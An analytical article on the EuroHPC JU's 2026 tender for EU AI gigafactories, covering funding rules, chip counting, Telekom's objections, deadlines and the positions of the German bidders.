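EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven gigafactories in two classes. The winners start with a smaller first phase and expand in a second.

| | Smaller class | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase two (total) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase one | 100 million euros | 200 million euros |
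| EU money per project, phase two | Up to 400 million euros | Up to 800 million euros |
| Power for computing, phase two | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

EuroHPC measures each site's chips in units of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, and counts newer chips as more than one unit. A B200, the type Telekom uses in Munich, counts as 3.2 units, and a chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks counts as about 7.3. A bidder could therefore reach the larger class's final minimum of 100,000 units with 31,250 B200s or about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips.

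EuroHPC's counting method changes how the private German sites compare with a gigafactory. The 10,000 chips in Munich's first stage would count as 32,000 if they were all B200s. That is four fifths of the larger class's minimum for phase one, whereas the unadjusted count is a quarter of it. The true figure is probably lower, because some of Telekom's cards are of another type. The 100,000 chips that Schwarz plans for Lübbenau would count as about three times the final minimum if they were all B200s.

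The EU's cost estimate in the specifications, 4 to 5 billion euros or more per gigafactory, also looks more realistic by this measure. At Munich's rough price of 100,000 euros per chip, 31,250 B200s would cost about 3.1 billion euros, compared with 10 billion for 100,000.

But the scoring encourages bidders to go well beyond the minimum. In the larger class, points for size rise until a site reaches 70,000 units in phase one and 200,000 in phase two. A bidder that offered only the minimum would lose 10 of the 100 points in the final score. Price accounts for another 25 points, and EuroHPC expects large discounts for the public buyers. A strong bid therefore offers a large site and cheap computing time for the public buyers, and the operator of a larger site has more capacity left to sell to other customers.

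### Where the 10 billion euros come from

In phase one, the EU would pay 100 million euros for each of the four projects in the smaller class and 200 million for each of the three in the larger class, for a total of 1 billion. In phase two, it would pay 400 million for each smaller project and 800 million for each larger one, for a total of 4 billion. The member states have to at least match the EU's 5 billion, which brings public funding to at least the advertised 10 billion.

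Only 2 of the 10 billion euros are firm. The EU's first billion is in its current budget, which runs to the end of 2027. Its other 4 billion depend on the budget for 2028 to 2034, a successor to EuroHPC and later funding decisions. The member states' contributions to phase two are also only indicative. On the day of the launch, Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) made much the same point about the EU's share.

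The EU's payments may not exceed 17 percent of what the operator spends on computing equipment, so a project in the larger class would have to buy about 5.9 billion euros of equipment to receive the maximum 1 billion euros. A site that only just met the minimum, with 3.1 billion euros of equipment, could receive at most about 530 million from the EU and the same amount from Germany.

The same cap explains the EU's headline figure of 30 billion euros for the whole programme. Four projects in the smaller class would each need about 2.9 billion euros' worth of equipment to draw their full funding, and three in the larger class would each need about 5.9 billion, for a total of 29.4 billion. Buildings and running costs would be extra.

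The German bidders are competing with each other at least as much as with bidders abroad. EuroHPC will not select a project unless the host country can fund the national share. If higher-ranked German bids use up the German budget, a lower-ranked one drops out, even if it scored better than foreign rivals. The federal government's 1 billion euros could cover the first phase of several sites, but the full expansion of only one.

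### Public buyers as customers

Under the final terms, the operator finances and builds the site and has up to 18 months from signing the contract to start operating. Public payments begin once the site is operating and run for five years. In earlier answers to questions, EuroHPC JU had planned to let bidders choose between this arrangement and an upfront contribution to the equipment. Investors now have to raise the whole cost of construction before any public money arrives.

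In the larger class, 60 percent of the computing time that the public buyers initially purchase is for a managed platform on which developers can train and run models. The other 40 percent is for ready-made AI services, meant mainly for public administrations and smaller firms. An operator therefore needs software and support staff as well as chips.

EuroHPC says it is limiting the public share because it wants the gigafactories to survive commercially without permanent subsidies, and because it sees the state as an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases reduce the risk for private investors. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than 20 billion euros. The guaranteed purchases meet part of what the KI Bundesverband asked for in 2025, and the dispute is now about whether they are large enough.

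### Höttges's objection

Tim Höttges thinks they are not. At a Telekom press conference on 9 November 2026, he said he was somewhat disappointed by the tender. According to Bernhard, he made three points:

- The original plan had been for utilisation of 30 to 35 percent, but this referred only to the computing part. In the end, he said, it came to 10 to 15 percent at most.
- Operators would have to keep 60 percent of their capacity available for the public sector, which would leave them with high costs for idle machines.
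- Telekom's investors could not finance the project on these terms for now.

The first figure most likely describes the public purchases, not the site's total utilisation. The EU's 17 percent and a matching national contribution add up to 34 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, puts the public share at up to a third. The 2025 drafts allowed up to 35 percent. Höttges's remark about the computing part also fits this reading.

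He is right that 34 percent of the equipment cost does not pay for 34 percent of a site. The operator's prices also have to cover the building, electricity, staff and interest, so the same money buys a smaller share of the capacity.

A project in the larger class could have 5.9 billion euros' worth of equipment and receive the full 2 billion in public purchases. Those purchases would cover as little as 15 percent of its costs only if building the site and running it for five years cost over 13 billion euros. For the share to fall to 10 percent, the total would have to reach 20 billion. Electricity explains little of the difference between the equipment cost and these totals. A site drawing 150 megawatts around the clock would use about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which at an assumed 15 cents each comes to about 1 billion euros over five years. If everything else cost another 3 billion,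 the total would be about 10 billion and the public share about 20 percent.

On these assumptions, 10 to 15 percent looks somewhat low but not absurd. Höttges may also have counted on less than the full public funding. The firm contributions from the EU and Germany in phase one are only 400 million euros, or 8 to 10 percent of a full site costing 4 to 5 billion. That comparison is too pessimistic because an operator can wait for the phase two money before starting the expansion.

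Höttges's "at most" is too strong, because the public purchases set a minimum for utilisation and the operator can sell the remaining capacity to companies. The specifications allow American cloud providers to take large blocks of it as anchor customers and run their own services there, largely exempt from the sovereignty rules. Such contracts could fill a site quickly, but they would also give a central role in the programme to the companies that the EU wants to depend on less.

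The claim about 60 percent is the hardest to reconcile with the tender. The specifications' rules on the budget, the minimum requirements and the award do not reserve 60 percent of a site for public users. For the larger class, they do include a figure of 60 percent, but it is the managed platform's share of the computing time the public buys. If the public bought 20 percent of a site's capacity, the platform would account for 12 percent of the site's capacity. Höttges may have meant the platform's 60 percent share, or a clause in the model contract that accompanies the specifications.

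A smaller obligation could leave machines idle. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the public buyers can ask for their computing time in one undivided block. The operator would then have to move other customers' work or keep chips free. But the operator only has to make its best efforts, and the two sides have to agree on the arrangements, so this is much weaker than a standing reservation of 60 percent.

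His third point is harder to test, because Bernhard does not name the investors or report the return they expect. Even if the 60 percent is wrong, the investors have understandable reasons for caution, because they would be financing the construction alone, with most of the later public money not yet approved and most of the capacity unsold.

### Demand in Munich

Telekom's own data centre is the best available evidence on whether German companies would buy that capacity. The first stage had sold out, and Telekom announced at the same press conference that it would double the number of high-performance chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, for just under 250 million euros. Höttges said the expansion was also fully used and a third stage was being planned. Ferri Abolhassan said he had enough prospective customers to equip six or seven more floors "without any problem".

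The users include the chemical park operator Currenta, the robotics software company Wandelbots and the legal AI company Noxtua. According to Abolhassan, tests of new vehicle functions at Daimler Truck now take less than one day, down from seven.

The expansion is surprisingly cheap, given that the first stage cost about 1 billion euros. Telekom probably spent part of that billion on the building and on software it does not have to buy again, or the doubling may apply only to the most powerful chips. Telekom did not say how many it was adding. Either way, 100,000 euros per chip is probably too high for later stages, and a gigafactory could cost less than an estimate based on the first Munich figures.

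The expansion also brings Telekom's Munich site close to 20 megawatts without EU money. EuroHPC gives 20 to 50 megawatts as a guide for the first phase of a gigafactory in the larger class. Phase two requires 150 megawatts, more than seven times the bottom of the phase one range.

Telekom reports a queue of customers in Munich but doubts that a gigafactory would be sufficiently used. In Munich, it can add chips floor by floor as customers sign up, whereas a gigafactory's operator has to commit to at least 40,000 units within 18 months and plan for 100,000 before it knows who will use most of them. Abolhassan said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them asked whether Telekom could find enough customers to earn the investment back. Full floors in Munich show real demand at one size and price. The prospective customers for a further six or seven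 floors have not necessarily signed anything, and a gigafactory would need many more of them.

### The deadlines

EuroHPC first set the deadline for both classes at 12 November 2026, but by 20 October it had moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the extension to a lack of bids. A lack of bids at that stage is weak evidence of low interest, because companies usually submit tenders of up to 300 pages shortly before the deadline.

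On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for the smaller class only, because the member states needed more time to pass their budgets and confirm their contributions. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the new date as 4 February 2027. The deadline for the larger class stayed at 3 December until the end of November, when EuroHPC moved it to 30 December to give bidders more time, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported.

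The German bidders therefore have to submit by 30 December. They can't use the February date, because Germany is taking part in the larger class and, according to the June slides, each country commits money to only one class.

The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction is to start the same year. Under the timetable in the June slides, checking and ranking the bids would take roughly seven weeks, so a decision on the larger class would come in the second half of February at the earliest. If the contracts followed in March, the first phase would have to be running by September 2028.

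### Where the German bidders stand

Telekom had not made an investment decision by November. Höttges prefers Bavaria, but he said that many issues were unresolved and gave no timetable. He did not consider location or power supply the limiting factor, and thought a site could reach 100 megawatts or more if everything worked out. Telekom said it was considering with partners whether to expand its involvement in Bavaria. The Bavarian government has its own project in the state, Blue Swan, but Bernhard mentions no link between it and Telekom's plans.

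Schwarz Digits has said less about the tender. The latest known report that it intends to bid is a dpa-AFX article published on Börse Online on the day of the launch. Since then Schwarz has announced a data centre at Dummerstorf, with 240 megawatts planned by 2033. That would be more than enough power for the larger class, but the site may grow too slowly for a tender that requires the first phase within 18 months of the contract. Lübbenau, which Schwarz is already developing, looks like the better candidate. The rules allow one project to have several sites in a country as long as one of them reaches 75,000 units, so Schwarz could also combine the two, but it has not announced a plan to do so. Schwarz has its own uses for new data centres, so the Dummerstorf investment does not show that it has given up on the EU money.

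The dpa-AFX list also included Blue Swan, Impossible Cloud of Hamburg, and a partnership between Ionos and Hochtief. The partnership dated from the 2025 expression of interest and has apparently ended.

In October, Hochtief was still looking for more partners. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 20 October, which relays research by Handelsblatt, it was preparing a bid in the larger class, examining several sites and negotiating with the telecommunications company Vodafone. Hochtief's parent company, ACS, was still pursuing a rival bid in the same class with Telefónica and the bank Santander. The rules permit this if the two companies prepare their bids independently, but there are only three places, so a win for ACS would reduce Hochtief's chances.

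Hochtief's two known partners, Vodafone and Ionos, then withdrew from the planned consortium, according to a 3 December report by Unternehmen-Heute, which again cites Handelsblatt and its three insiders. All three companies declined to comment. The report gives no reason for the withdrawal and no indication of whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

The rules may explain the timing. Once the deadline has passed, a consortium that loses a member is normally out of the competition, and all members are jointly liable for the contract. A partner with doubts therefore had good reason to leave before 30 December.

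Losing Ionos is serious for Hochtief because Ionos was the partner with a cloud business and customers. A bidder must show that it, or a company it works with, has recently run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts and earned at least 5 million euros from selling AI computing or similar services. Hochtief would probably need a new operator within four weeks, over Christmas, and that company would have to accept the terms that Telekom's investors were unwilling to finance.
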